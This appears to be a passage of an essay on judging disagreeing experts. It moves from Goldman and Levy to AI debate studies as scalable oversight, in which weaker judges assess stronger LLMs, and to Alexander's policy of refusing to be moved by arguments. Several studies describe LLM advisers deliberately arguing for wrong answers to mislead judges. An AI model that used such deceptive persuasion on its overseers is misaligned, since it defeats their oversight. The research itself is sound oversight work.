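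A novice usually can't tell whether the technical claims in an argument are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this an inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more, and he warns that a polished manner can give the same impression. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to look better than a real expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

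The number of experts on each side matters only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose a reviewer recommends 80% of the funds that would suit the saver and 40% of those that wouldn't, a likelihood ratio of 2. If she is 20% confident that a fund suits her, one recommendation raises that to 33%. Five independent recommendations multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise her confidence to 89%. If four of the reviewers copy the fifth, she should stay at 33%. Goldman showed that the same holds for followers who copy only some of the time, as long as they are equally likely to copy a true opinion and a false one.

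Coady (2023), in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for instance, if followers are good at choosing whom to copy, because their choice is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. Levy's objection is more practical. Climate sceptics dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and a novice can't easily judge whether they're right. Scientists properly rely on each other's work all the time, and it takes detailed knowledge of the field to know how much reliance is too much.

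Credentials are easy to look up, but Levy points out that both sides of a long dispute can usually find experts with impressive ones. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported industry-backed campaigns to cast doubt on established science.

As evidence of bias, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of those sponsored by non-profit organizations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap could be because companies choose to study their most promising drugs, but a novice would still be right to give more weight to a source without a conflict of interest. Levy replies that both sides often have something to gain. Climate scientists, for example, depend on grants and prestige. He doesn't think this distorts their work the way industry money distorts their opponents',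 but he doubts that a novice could establish the difference.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something others don't. Levy answers that a driver can tell that the brake pads her mechanic installed work, but not whether she needed them. Similarly, the saver can see that a fund has grown, but not whether its manager was skilled or lucky.

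Levy concludes that people can use these signs only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the signs help people who start with good sources and may mislead those who don't. This is persuasive for long public disputes, in which one side has had the money and time to imitate every sign of expertise. The saver's problem is easier because she can find out which of two advisers earns a commission, and probably neither has spent years building a false scientific record. But a deceiver with more to gain has more reason to imitate whatever she checks.

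### Making the advisers argue with each other

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. Two LLMs that could read the story argued over three rounds, one for each of the two possible answers. Software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single LLM adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

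| Judges | Correct with no help | Correct with one adviser | Correct with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, LLM judges became more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. When a single adviser became more persuasive, the judges became less accurate. The debate result is some evidence against Levy's view that argument mainly rewards polish. But the judges had access to verified quotations, evidence that a debater couldn't invent.

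Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic, with LLMs as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. They also did better with debate than without help when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. When the judges had the same information as the debaters but were less capable, debate helped little or not at all.

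In another version, the first debater or the single adviser chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how real advice works. A single adviser convinced the judge equally well whether its answer was right or wrong. In a debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often, so an opponent can also talk a listener out of good advice.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can correct people who start with false beliefs. People with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judged 70.1% of claims correctly with the help of a debate. LLMs that imitated people with similar backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

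In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite contrast between people and AI. They chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

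Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people, so its 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is harder to explain by chance. So debate seems to help people, though about four in ten still chose the false answer.

People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right after a debate, although it is nearly worthless in lie detection. People who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

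The results for AI judges depended on the model. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. Using several judges didn't reliably help, a problem similar to the one with Goldman's followers. Discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach agreement, but raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven judges drawn from different models.

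*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one LLM proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second LLM, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker LLM judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two.

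The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to check. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic, apparently taking the critic's word instead. This explanation is tentative because there were only five combinations, but it fits the earlier results. If a critic points to an input that makes a program fail, the judge can test that input rather than having to decide whom to trust, as it must when the critic only disagrees.

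Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. So the saver may not need to stage a debate. She could show the adviser's written recommendation to a competent person with no stake in it and ask what is wrong or missing. The adviser could defeat this check by supplying the critic himself, or by making the recommendation so complicated that the critic can't explain the flaw in terms the saver could check.

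### Refusing to be moved

If no competent critic is available, a listener can decide in advance not to let certain arguments change her mind. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox account of ancient history and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox historians, whose theories were about as convincing but contradicted each other.

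If someone finds five incompatible theories convincing, at least four of them must be false, so being convinced is a poor sign of truth in that subject. Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe and ignore any argument against it, however good it sounded. This is rational because a convincing argument in such a subject is weak evidence, as is a very skilled persuader's case. He limits the policy mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, but thinks people who are easier to out-argue should use it more widely.

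The policy also rejects true conclusions, and how much this costs depends on how often the speaker is honest. Liu and colleagues' quiz, in which Claude's honest arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1, allows a rough estimate. Someone who ignored Claude completely would have avoided the loss but missed the gain. Ignoring it would therefore have been the better policy only if Claude argued for the right answer less than about 55% of the time:

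15.1 / (12.2 + 15.1) ≈ 0.55

Most people who offer advice are probably honest more often than that, so ignoring all advice would be a mistake. Ignoring it makes more sense when the speaker gains from one particular answer.

The policy also protects whatever the listener already believes, true or false. Alexander notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds strange. He is glad that some people still take unusual arguments seriously, because only they can discover that something everyone accepts is wrong. A deceiver who speaks first could also exploit the policy. A victim who already trusts a scammer may refuse to hear a friend's warning, especially if the scammer has predicted that friends won't understand.

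The saver can avoid some of these costs by separating what she believes from what she does. She can allow that the adviser's argument may be right, raise her confidence a little, and still not sign. Whether she should act depends on what she would gain if he is right and lose if he is wrong:

confidence needed = possible loss / (possible loss + possible gain)

Suppose moving her savings would gain her £2,000 if the argument is right and lose her £5,000 if it is wrong (a £2,500 exit charge and £2,500 of missed growth). She should move the money only if she is at least about 71% confident that the argument is right. If she could leave without charge as soon as she had doubts, and so lose only £1,000, about 33% would be enough. An argument she can't fully assess might therefore justify moving the money when she can leave early without charge, but not when she faces the larger loss.

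A deceiver therefore has a strong reason to make a decision look reversible. Romance-baiting scammers do this by letting victims withdraw small amounts, and the adviser does it by saying that the saver can leave the fund at any time. The saver should read the terms before she relies on that.
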